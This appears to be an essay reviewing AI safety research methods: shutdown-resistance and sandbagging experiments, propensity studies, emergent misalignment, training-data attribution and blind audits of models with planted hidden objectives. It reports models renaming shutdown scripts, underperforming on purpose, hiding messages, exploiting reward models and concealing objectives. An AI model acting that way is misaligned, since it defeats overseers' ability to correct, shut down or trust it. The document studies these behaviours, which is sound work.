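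*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that much research on scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals, has lacked some of these parts. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers collected striking anecdotes, such as a chimp signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. When Herb Terrace recorded every session with a chimp called Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Similarly, people who repeat the famous story of GPT-4 hiring a worker and lying to him to get past a CAPTCHA often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing.

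Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to report how often a behaviour occurs, include controls, and say what would count as evidence for their theory. One control they suggest is to present the same conflict with a harmless cover story. For example, a model that wavers between finishing a task and shutting down could be told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better. If it wavers as much in this case, the wavering is a response to contradictory instructions and has nothing to do with survival.

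### Why Gemini did not shut down

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested this kind of explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). Palisade Research, a safety organisation, had reported that several models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while working through maths problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda built a similar environment for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They told the model to keep running a command that supplied the next problem, and to submit all its answers at the end. On the third call, the model received a warning that the next call would shut the machine down. If the model obeyed, it could not submit its answers.

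They counted the model as compliant only if it immediately ran the command again. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage as a failure, so a model that briefly looked through some files before complying would pass Palisade's test but fail this stricter one. They ran each condition 1,000 times.

| Condition | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about a shutdown | 7% |
| Model told in advance that a shutdown may come and that it must comply | 84% |
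| Model told that this instruction takes precedence over all others | 100% |
| As above, and model told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model submits its answers | 100% |

Nobody had yet told the model to allow a shutdown in the first condition, so the 7% is not evidence of disobedience. The model mostly tried to submit early, save its results or read the scripts. The failures in the second condition (16%) are more worrying because they included attempts to rename the shutdown script or make it impossible to run. In these cases, the model's written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. This suggested that the model didn't know which instruction took priority. When the researchers told it, the failures stopped.

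In the third condition, the researchers also told the model to keep running the command, because it had sometimes done nothing, believing that this was how to accept a shutdown. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the rise from 84% to 100% came from settling the priority and how much came from the added instruction.

The last condition is the best evidence against a general drive to survive, because the model had nothing left to finish and shut down every time. The threat of replacement is a weaker test, because a model with a slight preference for survival might still obey an explicit order. Adding the threat to the second condition would have been more informative, since a slight preference could have pushed compliance below 84% there. The Google DeepMind researchers accept that their results do not rule out a mild preference for survival.

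OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs. But Palisade had clarified its own instructions without eliminating the resistance. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's wording in their environment, it worked less well than theirs. They see this sensitivity to wording as a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm.

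A commenter under the Google DeepMind post thought this missed the point, because avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, so a capable model given a goal will tend to resist. In the commenter's view, an overriding instruction only shows that today's models give instructions more weight. One of the researchers replied that resisting because shutdown would interrupt the current task is different from trying to preserve oneself whatever anyone has asked, and that the first is enough to explain the results. Palisade's researchers agree that they were mainly seeing something like a drive to complete the task. This experiment can't settle the remaining disagreement, which is about future models and situations in which nobody thought to write the overriding instruction.

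### What exactly did the experimenter change?

Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026), found a similar explanation for apparent sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. They gave DeepSeek R1 an arithmetic test along with a document saying that any model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would have some of its knowledge removed. R1 could score nearly 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, which looks like self-preservation.

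In its reasoning, however, R1 often quoted a sentence from the prompt saying that the testers wanted to find out whether it could be deployed. It combined this with the rule in the document and concluded that the testers wanted a low score. Gerson and Aditya removed the sentence and rewrote the document in two ways. R1's sandbagging rate fell to 6.5% with one version and 4.2% with the other. In o3, the rate fell from 31.6% to zero with the combined changes.

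They conclude that the behaviour came entirely from confusion about what the user wanted. I think this goes too far, because their edits also made the document longer and either marked the rule as a note for developers or moved it to a list of changes at the bottom. A model that did care about being deployed might have behaved better because it gave less attention to the rule. Their companion post, *Why Did My Model Do That?*, acknowledges that it is generally hard to know what such an edit has changed, but still rates careful edits as by far the best way to check a hypothesis. The result for o3 is also less certain because they could not read its full reasoning.

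*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, deals with this problem by varying 12 factors independently. The researchers built 11 environments in which a model could do something its users would not approve of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the model. They called six of the factors strategic because they should matter to a model pursuing its own goals. These included a threat to the model and a conflict between its goals and those of the humans. The other six included the date and instructions to consult people. The researchers registered their questions in advance and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

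With so many combinations, they needed a statistical model to separate the effects. They used a logistic regression, which for a given model and environment can be written

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

Here p is the probability of the unsanctioned behaviour, b sets the starting level for that model and environment, and each c is the contribution of one factor at its current setting. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds. A factor that doubles the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, or 50% to about 67%. This scale lets researchers compare effects between environments where the behaviour is rare and environments where it is common. Every run sets all 12 factors at random, so each run provides evidence about all of them.

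Strategic and non-strategic factors explained roughly equal shares of the changes in behaviour. Giving the model a goal, or a goal that conflicted with the humans' goals, raised the odds of bad behaviour by a factor of about 1.5. Where these two factors had a clear effect, it was in the expected direction 92% of the time, so the pattern does not depend on one odd scenario. Whether the bad behaviour would achieve anything made little difference. This is some evidence against the idea that the models were calculating consequences, though this information was less obvious in the prompts than the threats and conflicts were.

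UK AISI's summary, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, says the results support the view that earlier incidents partly reflected genuine misalignment. The paper itself is more cautious, and says it provides no direct evidence on the deeper questions. That caution seems right to me. One of the largest effects came from a scenario in which a user asked an assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it unless there was a goal conflict. But when Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that the models had often stopped to ask the user for clarification, as a careful assistant might when colleagues disagree.

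### Bad code and bad character

A behavioural experiment can also vary a model's training while measuring only its outputs. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026; preprint February 2025) describes the best-known example. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security vulnerability and no explanation. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. With the same fine-tuning, the rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

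Betley and colleagues used three controls, each testing a different explanation for the misalignment. They trained one group of models on secure code to test whether any training on code would cause it, and another to comply with harmful requests to test whether a loss of restrictions was enough. The third group learned from the same insecure code as the misaligned models, but in examples where users had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. None of the control models became misaligned in a similar way. The third control is the most informative because only the reason for writing the code differed. They therefore suggest that the misalignment depends on the intent the training examples seem to show.

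The researchers found the same effect with training data that contained no code. They instructed a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed the instructions and trained GPT-4o on the sequences, which often contained numbers such as 666. The trained model gave misaligned answers, especially to questions formatted like the training data. Sequences generated with no instructions, or with instructions to be helpful, had almost no effect.

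The answer format affected the insecure-code models' behaviour too. Some that had seemed fine gave misaligned answers when the researchers asked them to respond in Python strings, so a tester who used only ordinary questions would have missed the misalignment.

OpenAI followed up on this work by studying the model's internals. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that narrow training on incorrect data activates features for misaligned personas. One of these, a "toxic persona" feature, was particularly effective at controlling misalignment. Strengthening it made a model more misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment. Its activity also sometimes predicted that a training procedure would cause misalignment before tests of the model's answers detected any.

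Betley and colleagues could not have obtained either result from outputs alone. They could show that training examples with bad intent led to bad behaviour, but not what had changed inside the model. Still, the internal study depended on their behavioural experiments, which revealed the effect and ruled out several simple causes. OpenAI's most practical remedy, fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, also requires no access to internals. It could reverse the misalignment even when the data was unrelated to alignment.

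The persona result has held up in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare four open-weight models before and after misaligned training. The training strengthened features related to deception, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened ones related to safety and being an assistant. Steering with individual features made normal models misaligned up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models almost to normal. Sparse autoencoders did badly as detectors and steering tools in the comparisons of early 2025, but they have been useful for finding what training changed.

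A feature found by comparing a model before and after training might only describe the result of the change. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting a set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists. It also compares them with an equal number of random directions. This control matters because a random direction can work surprisingly well, as one did with the backdoored models.

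There are still rival explanations of emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses questionnaires that models answer in different personas, and proposes that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep those personas distinct and stable. If so, harmful training does more than shift the model towards one bad character. The paper calls for researchers to track internal measures throughout training, with matched harmless training as a control, and then intervene on the changes they find. This is a good use of internal methods because the questionnaires have produced a specific disagreement to resolve.

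### Letting models run the experiments

Researchers can now use other models to do much of the work in behavioural experiments. With Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic listed in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. An auditor model then acts it out with the target model, playing the user and making up the results of any tools, so the researcher doesn't have to write each message or build a working email system. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception. Järviniemi and colleagues expect simulated environments of this general kind to be much cheaper than hand-built ones, though less structured and possibly of lower quality.

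Unstructured audits make it harder to identify causes. If the auditor adapts to what the target model says, two conversations that began with one difference will soon have many. If the auditor keeps pushing until something goes wrong, the result shows only that the behaviour is possible. I would therefore use these audits to find behaviours worth studying, and a fixed design with controls to study them.

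Judges also make mistakes, which matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a target deceives the user in 50 of 10,000 conversations, and the judge catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 45 real cases and about 100 false ones, so more than two thirds of its flags will be wrong. A person can read the 145 transcripts and remove the false ones. A comparison between conditions is harder to correct if one condition, such as a threat to the model, makes the transcripts sound more sinister and so raises the judge's error rate.

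Researchers can reduce these errors by asking narrower questions. Järviniemi and colleagues told their judges which specific act to look for, such as suppressing a particular message, and revised the instructions until the judges' verdicts rarely differed from their own. Rajamanoharan and Nanda used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify Gemini's reasoning and had people check a sample of the classifications.

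### Asking a model what it values

Instead of building these elaborate scenarios, a researcher can ask the model about its preferences. Usually she offers it two options and records which one it picks. She has to repeat the question with the options swapped and the wording changed, because a choice that depends on order or phrasing doesn't show a preference between the options themselves. Even a consistent answer only shows what the model says it would choose.

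*Why Did My Model Do That?* describes an experiment in which a model's judgement of its own behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers asked. In a number-guessing game, the code revealed the location of a file containing the answer, and some models read the file. When the researchers continued the conversation and asked Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, whether reading the file had been legitimate, it said yes 80% of the time. When they gave it the full record to judge as an outside observer, it never said yes.

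The researchers called this rationalisation. A commenter suggested instead that the model has no settled view to misreport and forms a different one in each context. Both explanations fit the answers, and neither justifies treating one of the two figures as Kimi's real opinion. *Stated values, revealed habits* recommends thinking of a model's measured tendencies as habits rather than values. That seems a sensible default, because a habit can vary with the situation, so researchers do not have to decide which situation reveals the true model.

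### Rare behaviours and competing explanations

The researchers described the shutdown study as a brief investigation, but five sets of 1,000 short runs on one model were enough to make a general survival drive a poor explanation of what Palisade had seen. It would be hard to learn as much by analysing a circuit in the same time. Even a perfect score on 1,000 runs leaves some doubt, though. If a model fails each run independently with probability p, its chance of completing n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.3%, the chance of completing 1,000 is about 5%. So a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 failures in a million similar situations. To lower that limit to one in a million, researchers would need about 3 million runs without a failure, and they would still have tested only one situation.

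When a behaviour is rare, researchers often change the situation until it becomes common. Järviniemi and colleagues did this because they typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their scenarios. They warn that it can make a factor look like a cause when it isn't. Suppose a researcher keeps adjusting a scenario that includes a threat until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. She chose the scenario because it produced misbehaviour with the threat included, so almost any change would probably have reduced the rate. To limit this problem, they tested their adjustments on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. This makes the comparisons fairer, but the situations remain unlike ordinary use, and outputs from some of the models described the situation as a test.

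Running a model more times doesn't help distinguish between two explanations that predict the same outputs. *Model Incrimination*, which investigates concerning behaviour in six environments, recommends reading a model's reasoning for hypotheses and then testing them by changing the environment. This worked well for several questions. For example, the paper concludes that Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts because it generally favours actions that take less effort. The researchers found no evidence that Kimi believed these shortcuts went against the user's wishes, but confounds limited their confidence. Kimi's weights are public, so someone could look for such a belief with a probe if they could find labelled examples to train it on.

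## Tracing behaviour back to training data

Betley and colleagues could show that insecure code had caused misalignment because they already suspected the code. A developer who finds a strange behaviour in a finished model often doesn't know which data to suspect. The cause could be anywhere in trillions of tokens, and she can't retrain the model once for every document she might leave out. Training-data attribution is meant to estimate how the model's output would have changed without a particular document.

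### Estimating the effect of one document

The classic estimate is the influence function, which dates from the statistics of the 1970s and which Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give it as

I = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights after training and z is the document. L(z, θ) is the model's loss on the document, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. The researcher chooses f, the output to explain, such as the log-probability of a particular reply. ∇ means the gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each weight increases. H is the curvature of the average loss over all N training documents, a table of how much each entry in that loss's gradient changes when any weight changes, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The raised T means that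 the last step multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The document's gradient shows how the document pulls on the weights. The inverse curvature converts that pull into a change in the weights, which is large where the loss is flat and small where it curves steeply. The gradient of the output converts the change in the weights into a change in the reply. Multiplying I by 1/N estimates the effect of adding a copy of the document, and multiplying by −1/N the effect of removing one.

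Suppose a model has a single weight θ and outputs 3θ, and its loss on a document with target z is (θ − z)². Training on three documents with targets 2, 4 and 9 gives θ = 5, their average, so the output is 15. For the third document, the gradient of the loss is 2 × (5 − 9) = −8. The curvature is 2 and the gradient of the output is 3, so I = −3 × ½ × (−8) = 12. Leaving this document out should change the output by −12/3 = −4. Retraining on the other two documents gives θ = 3 and an output of 9, a change of −6. The estimate is too small because it assumes a tiny change to the data, and this document was a third of it. With 1,000 documents, the estimate would be only 0.1% too small.

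Neural networks cause worse problems because training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, and many settings of the weights may fit the data equally well, in which case H may have no inverse. Several earlier studies had found influence functions inaccurate for modern networks. Grosse and colleagues therefore adopted a substitute question from Bae and others, which is how the weights would shift if the document counted slightly more while the weights and predictions stayed close to their present values. This question always has an answer, but the answer can differ from the effect of training from scratch without the document. Grosse and colleagues expect this approach to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of a complex circuit.

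### Why curvature is expensive

H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with a billion weights it would have 10<sup>18</sup> entries, making it far too large to store and invert. Older methods approximated the effect of H⁻¹ iteratively, which could take thousands of steps for each query, and each step took at least as much compute as a gradient.

Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each layer separately and assumes that the layer's inputs are independent of the gradients that flow back to it. This lets them split the layer's curvature table into two much smaller ones. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full table would have 10<sup>12</sup> entries, while the two small tables have a million each. A correction then adjusts the scale of the curvature in each of a million directions. Researchers do most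 of this work once for each model and reuse the results for every query.

The remaining difficulty is computing the documents' gradients. Doing this for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, and a simple search would repeat it for every query. Grosse and colleagues compressed the queries so that many could share one pass through the data. They scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, which was only a fraction of the corpus. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters, compared with 300 million for the largest in earlier work.

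Grosse and colleagues looked for the training texts that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to a shutdown and said it enjoyed living. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the texts shared the reply's theme. In the most influential one, a lonely computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and another described a man struggling to survive in a desert. Grosse and colleagues think such results suggest that role-playing comes from imitation rather than sophisticated planning. Experiments on outputs can't provide this kind of evidence. However, the models they analysed were pretrained models smaller than the assistant, so the result concerns how a model becomes able to produce such a reply and doesn't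 explain why the assistant gave it.

No single training sequence had much effect on a model's reply. In one model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. For the eight queries whose influence scores the researchers plotted, no sequence would have raised the reply's log-probability by as much as 1, which would multiply its probability by about 2.7. A developer who wanted to remove such a behaviour would therefore have to find a whole class of documents.

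Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against their substitute question, because retraining would have taken too much compute. They also ignored the attention weights. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested this second shortcut on a tiny model with about 1.6 million relevant weights, and the accuracy score fell from 0.612 to 0.523. That is a loss of about a seventh, though the paper describes it as not substantial.

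### Looking for the model's own words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds passages in a model's reply that appear word for word in its training data, so it needs no gradients. It covers the Allen Institute for AI's flagship OLMo models, whose training data is public. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

The search is fast because Liu and colleagues sorted every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. To find the longest match for a piece of the reply, the system finds where that piece would fall in the order and compares it with its two neighbours. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches and retrieves up to ten documents for each. An average query took 4.46 seconds on a machine without GPUs, though the index needed 40 terabytes of fast storage. In one example, OLMo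 solved a combinatorics competition problem, and the system found a line of OLMo's arithmetic word for word in the post-training data.

This is good evidence that the model had seen the line, but Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that the matching document caused the output. The model might have produced the same line without it. The search also misses anything the model has rephrased. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on pieces of 7 tokens, but trailed it by 30 to 45 percentage points on a ranking measure for pieces longer than 15 tokens, because each new name interrupted the match.

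Word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training data are least informative about what the model decides. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced OLMo-2-32B's answers to moral questions back to its training data and found little copying overall. Of the copied tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. Decisions are presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain some of the difference. Still, matching seems unlikely to explain flattery, since a phrase like "you're right" must occur in a vast number of documents.

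### Training again

The most direct way to trace a behaviour to training data is to retrain the model on different data. Testing one document at a time would take as many training runs as there are documents. Barez and colleagues describe a method that needs fewer runs, called datamodels, which Ilyas and others introduced in 2022. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record each model's answer to a test question, and fit a linear regression that predicts the answer from the documents in each model's training set. If models trained on a document flatter the user 30% of the time, and otherwise similar models trained without it do so 22% of the time, the document's coefficient is 8 percentage points.

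This method can find effects that nobody would guess from reading the text, but it takes far too much compute to use on a large language model. A later method, TRAK, approximates the network as a linear model and averages over a few trained models. Barez and colleagues report that it matches the quality of datamodels with much less compute. TracIn avoids retraining by comparing the gradients of the document and the output at several checkpoints from the original run. It doesn't need the inverse curvature, but it is less accurate if the checkpoints are too far apart.

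Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that researchers often confuse the different questions these methods can answer. Data that a model sees later in training has more influence on it, so a document's effect depends on when the model sees it. Researchers can reshuffle the data and retrain to find a document's typical effect across possible runs, or keep the original run fixed to find its effect on one particular model. The first answer is more useful to a developer choosing data for her next model, and the second to somebody investigating an incident.

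Retraining is also the best test of estimates that take less compute. Researchers can discard the examples that a method ranks as most influential, train again, and see whether the behaviour weakens. Kowal and colleagues did this with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They used four fine-tuning datasets in which half the examples were normal and half contained harmful opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school maths. A language model rated how "evil" the models became on a scale from 0 to 100.

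Removing the top-ranked examples substantially lowered the score in every setting. Training only on those examples raised it. Training on the full insecure-code dataset produced a score near 1, while training on its most influential part produced scores about ten times higher.

Attribution has done badly in other tests. Kowal and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which simple keyword search matched or beat influence-based methods at finding the texts behind a fact, and a 2024 study in which large influence scores corresponded to negligible changes in behaviour. Their own results were more favourable because many examples in each dataset shared the same fault, so an error about any one of them hardly mattered. These results support using attribution to rank groups of examples in a fine-tuning dataset, but they are much weaker evidence that it can identify one important document in a pretraining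 corpus.

### Screening data with a direction

Influence functions normally trace one particular reply back to training data, and may return documents that share only its incidental details. One of Kowal and colleagues' models answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. They used sparse-autoencoder features to group the training data that each method identified as influential. Ordinary influence functions yielded topics such as legal terms and tax relief, while their own method, Concept Influence, yielded criminality and conspiracy theories.

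Concept Influence replaces f with the strength of a direction in the model's activations, such as one for evil. The calculation estimates which examples would strengthen the concept, regardless of the reply's wording. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) had already examined which examples taught a model a concept. Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets in the retraining tests, but took as long as ordinary influence functions.

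Kowal and colleagues also show that leaving out the curvature and some other terms gives a measure that takes much less compute. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025) had used this measure in *Persona Vectors* to screen fine-tuning data. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait. The measure takes how strongly the trait appears in the training response and subtracts how strongly it appears in the response the model would have given on its own. Suppose one training response scores 6 for flattery and the model's own response scores 5.5, while another training response scores 4 and the model's own scores 0. The second example should change the model more, but a filter that looks only at the training responses would rank the first one higher.

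Since both methods need only the original model, a developer can use them before fine-tuning. The comparison took 142 seconds for 1,000 examples, an eighth of the time influence functions took. Both methods did well when the training examples resembled the behaviour in question, but much worse on the maths mistakes, where the simpler filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, so the activations it produces may be far from the evil direction, even if training on many wrong sums makes the model worse.

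The simple filter did best on a real dataset of conversations with an assistant. Training on the whole dataset raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and raised a measure of instruction-following from 38 to 67. Training on the 5% of examples that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following with an evil score of 0.8. Some of this improvement may come from using less data, because the evil score generally rose with the amount of data. The evil scores were also very low throughout. Still, the filter takes so little compute that even a small improvement could justify using it.

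### When the data looks harmless

A language model could probably have spotted the bad examples in most of these datasets by reading them. *Subliminal Learning*, by Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), describes a case in which reading doesn't help. The researchers told a model that it loved owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained other text, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest. The copy chose owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misalignment spread in the same way, even after they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

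The trait generally did not pass between models built on different base models. This suggests that the lists contain no message about owls that any reader could decode. When two models start from the same weights, training one to reproduce the other's numbers also moves its weights towards the other's, so it acquires the preference for owls too. Cloud and colleagues prove a version of this for a single small training step.

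Verbatim matching would find nothing, because an answer about owls shares no text with a list of numbers. Screening with an owl direction might fail for the same reason as with the maths mistakes. Influence functions have a better chance in principle, since they work with the weights rather than the text's meaning, but the effect of each list is probably tiny. Retraining with the entire dataset left out would reveal the cause, if somebody thought to try it. A simpler precaution is to record which model wrote each piece of training data, because the source matters more than the content here.

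### Studying how behaviour forms

Researchers usually start tracing an unwanted behaviour to its training data once the model already has it. Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers should study how behaviour develops during training, and criticise the habit of repairing finished models. When the image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but left the model's bias in place. Biderman and colleagues say that safety training has similar weaknesses, and that users can sometimes get round it by asking a question in the past tense.

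Some researchers want a theory that would let developers predict a model's properties, intervene if training is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. Laboratories can already forecast a model's loss from its size and computing budget, but memorisation is harder to predict. Checkpoints from partway through training are a better guide to what the finished model will memorise than smaller, fully trained models are, but nobody can yet reliably identify those passages in advance.

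Studying training can also correct mechanistic explanations. Neurons that respond to only one class of output once seemed promising for understanding networks. Researchers then found that these neurons harmed performance, and later that they were left over from an early stage of training. Someone who studied only the finished network could easily have thought them important to how it works. Biderman and colleagues also cite work that followed circuits through training and across model sizes. The neurons involved kept changing, but the overall mechanism stayed much the same. This is another reason to trust a coarse mechanistic claim more than a detailed diagram.

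Developers under pressure to release a model may reply that they need safeguards now. Biderman and colleagues accept this and see their programme as a supplement. But their best examples concern loss, memorisation and grammar, and they have had no comparable success with deception. Barez and colleagues, whose survey shares three authors with the position paper, report some early progress on safety. In one study, activations measured before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned the model would be afterwards. In others, removing hazardous material from the training data made that knowledge much harder to restore by fine-tuning, an advantage over the "unlearning" methods that Nanda criticised.

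Outsiders can do little of this work on leading models. Liu and colleagues note that training corpora are often proprietary, and Arb Research describes the main Chinese developers as having mostly "open weights and closed data". A researcher can download such a model and train probes on it or trace its circuits, but can't search its pretraining corpus or follow its behaviour from one checkpoint to the next. Fine-tuning is the main exception, because anyone who fine-tunes an open model has all the data for that stage. Access to data also varied between teams in the hidden-objective audit described in the next section.

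Developers could search their training data on behalf of outsiders without releasing all of it, since OLMoTrace works for any model whose provider has the full data. But Liu and colleagues warn that the tool can expose copyrighted text, personal information and toxic material, which gives companies a reason to refuse.

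## Blind audits of models with planted faults

In an auditing game, researchers plant a fault in a model and ask other people, or AI agents, to find it. These games provide more direct evidence than most about how to divide research effort, because the organisers know the right answer and can test several methods on the same problem. Two auditors who have spent the same time on the same model are much easier to compare than a probe that detects harmful requests and a circuit that explains a rhyme, which serve different purposes.

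### How a game works

The organisers choose a behaviour, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and train it into a copy of an ordinary model. They check that the copy shows the behaviour more often than the original does. A model trained this way often admits to the behaviour when asked, so they usually train the model to deny it as well. They then give the model to auditors who know nothing about the behaviour or the training and have a fixed set of tools and limited time. The auditors report what they think is wrong, and a judge compares their report with the behaviour that was planted.

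To find out what one tool adds, the organisers run the audit with and without it and keep everything else the same. A person can do each audit only once, because afterwards they know what the planted fault is. Recent studies have therefore used AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times.

These studies call a tool black-box if it uses only the model's inputs and outputs, and white-box if it reads or alters the model's activations. Some black-box tools need more access than a chat window provides. With prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. An auditor can also have the model write the user's next message or continue plain text outside any conversation. A model that has learned to keep a secret as an assistant may be more likely to reveal it outside that role.

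### Four teams and a hidden objective

Later studies took much of their design from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. The objective concerned reward models, the networks used in place of human raters during preference training. Reward models make mistakes, and a model in training can learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents describing such mistakes, one of which was giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the mistakes and to conceal its objective. The model also exploited mistakes that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just a few habits.

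Three of the four teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. All three had access to both the weights and the training data. The fourth team had neither, and failed. The result therefore can't show whether the weights or the data made the difference. With only four teams, it could also reflect who was on them. To separate the effects of weights and data, the organisers would have needed a team with only the weights and another with only the data.

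The training data in this game was also unusually helpful, because the planted documents described the reward models' mistakes in plain English and a team could find an account of the fault by searching for the right word. Somebody investigating a natural fault will rarely have such documents. Internal tools may have helped the teams decide what to search for, but we can't tell how much from the number of teams that succeeded. In a later automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model, agents with a natural language autoencoder did better than the baselines and could succeed without the training data, so internals can sometimes be enough, at least for one planted fault.

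### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted a comparison that didn't depend on a single model, so they trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and scepticism about AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They also used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing. The weaker kind gave a model examples of replies that kept the behaviour hidden, and the stronger kind also marked confessions as bad examples.

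The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. In each of the 13 set-ups, the auditor ran 16 times against every model, for a total of 896 runs per set-up.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding prefilling, user messages or plain-text continuation made almost no difference, with success rates between 34.5% and 35.0%. But when a second model generated up to 100 varied prompts at a time for these techniques and returned all the results, the success rate rose to 51.6% with prefilling, 53.2% with user messages and 58.0% with plain text.

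No white-box tool did as well as these three. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group of models. The logit lens, which translates activations from a middle layer into the words the model would predict from them, also gave little benefit. Steering the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%. Activation oracles and another form of steering were the best white-box tools, and each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

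These averages combine groups of models with very different results. The easiest group had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training. On these models, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone, but plain-text continuation with generated prompts reached 86.6%. On models with the stronger secrecy training, the white-box tools averaged 3.5 points below chat for models trained on documents and 3.8 points below for those trained on demonstrations. If each run counts as an independent trial, the standard error of these differences is about 3.5 points, so the losses could easily be due to chance, and even the 6.7-point gain on the easiest group is less than twice the standard error.

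On the hardest group, which combined demonstrations with the stronger secrecy training, no tool of either kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points. The black-box tools' lead therefore came mostly from models trained on documents. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own fault is likely to produce something similar when asked to continue plain text, so the text-continuation tool succeeded partly because of how the organisers planted the fault.

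The comparison also gave the black-box tools more flexibility. The agent could give them a hint about what to try and call them again as it learned more. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle tools took no instructions and returned results from the same 50 general prompts every time, so the agent couldn't use them to examine a conversation that had just gone strangely. The results are good evidence that fixed output from a model's activations is less useful than a flexible way of questioning the model, but weaker evidence about what an interpretability researcher could do with the same autoencoder.

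### Evidence that the agent did not use

Some tools produced accurate evidence about a behaviour but did not help the agent identify it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

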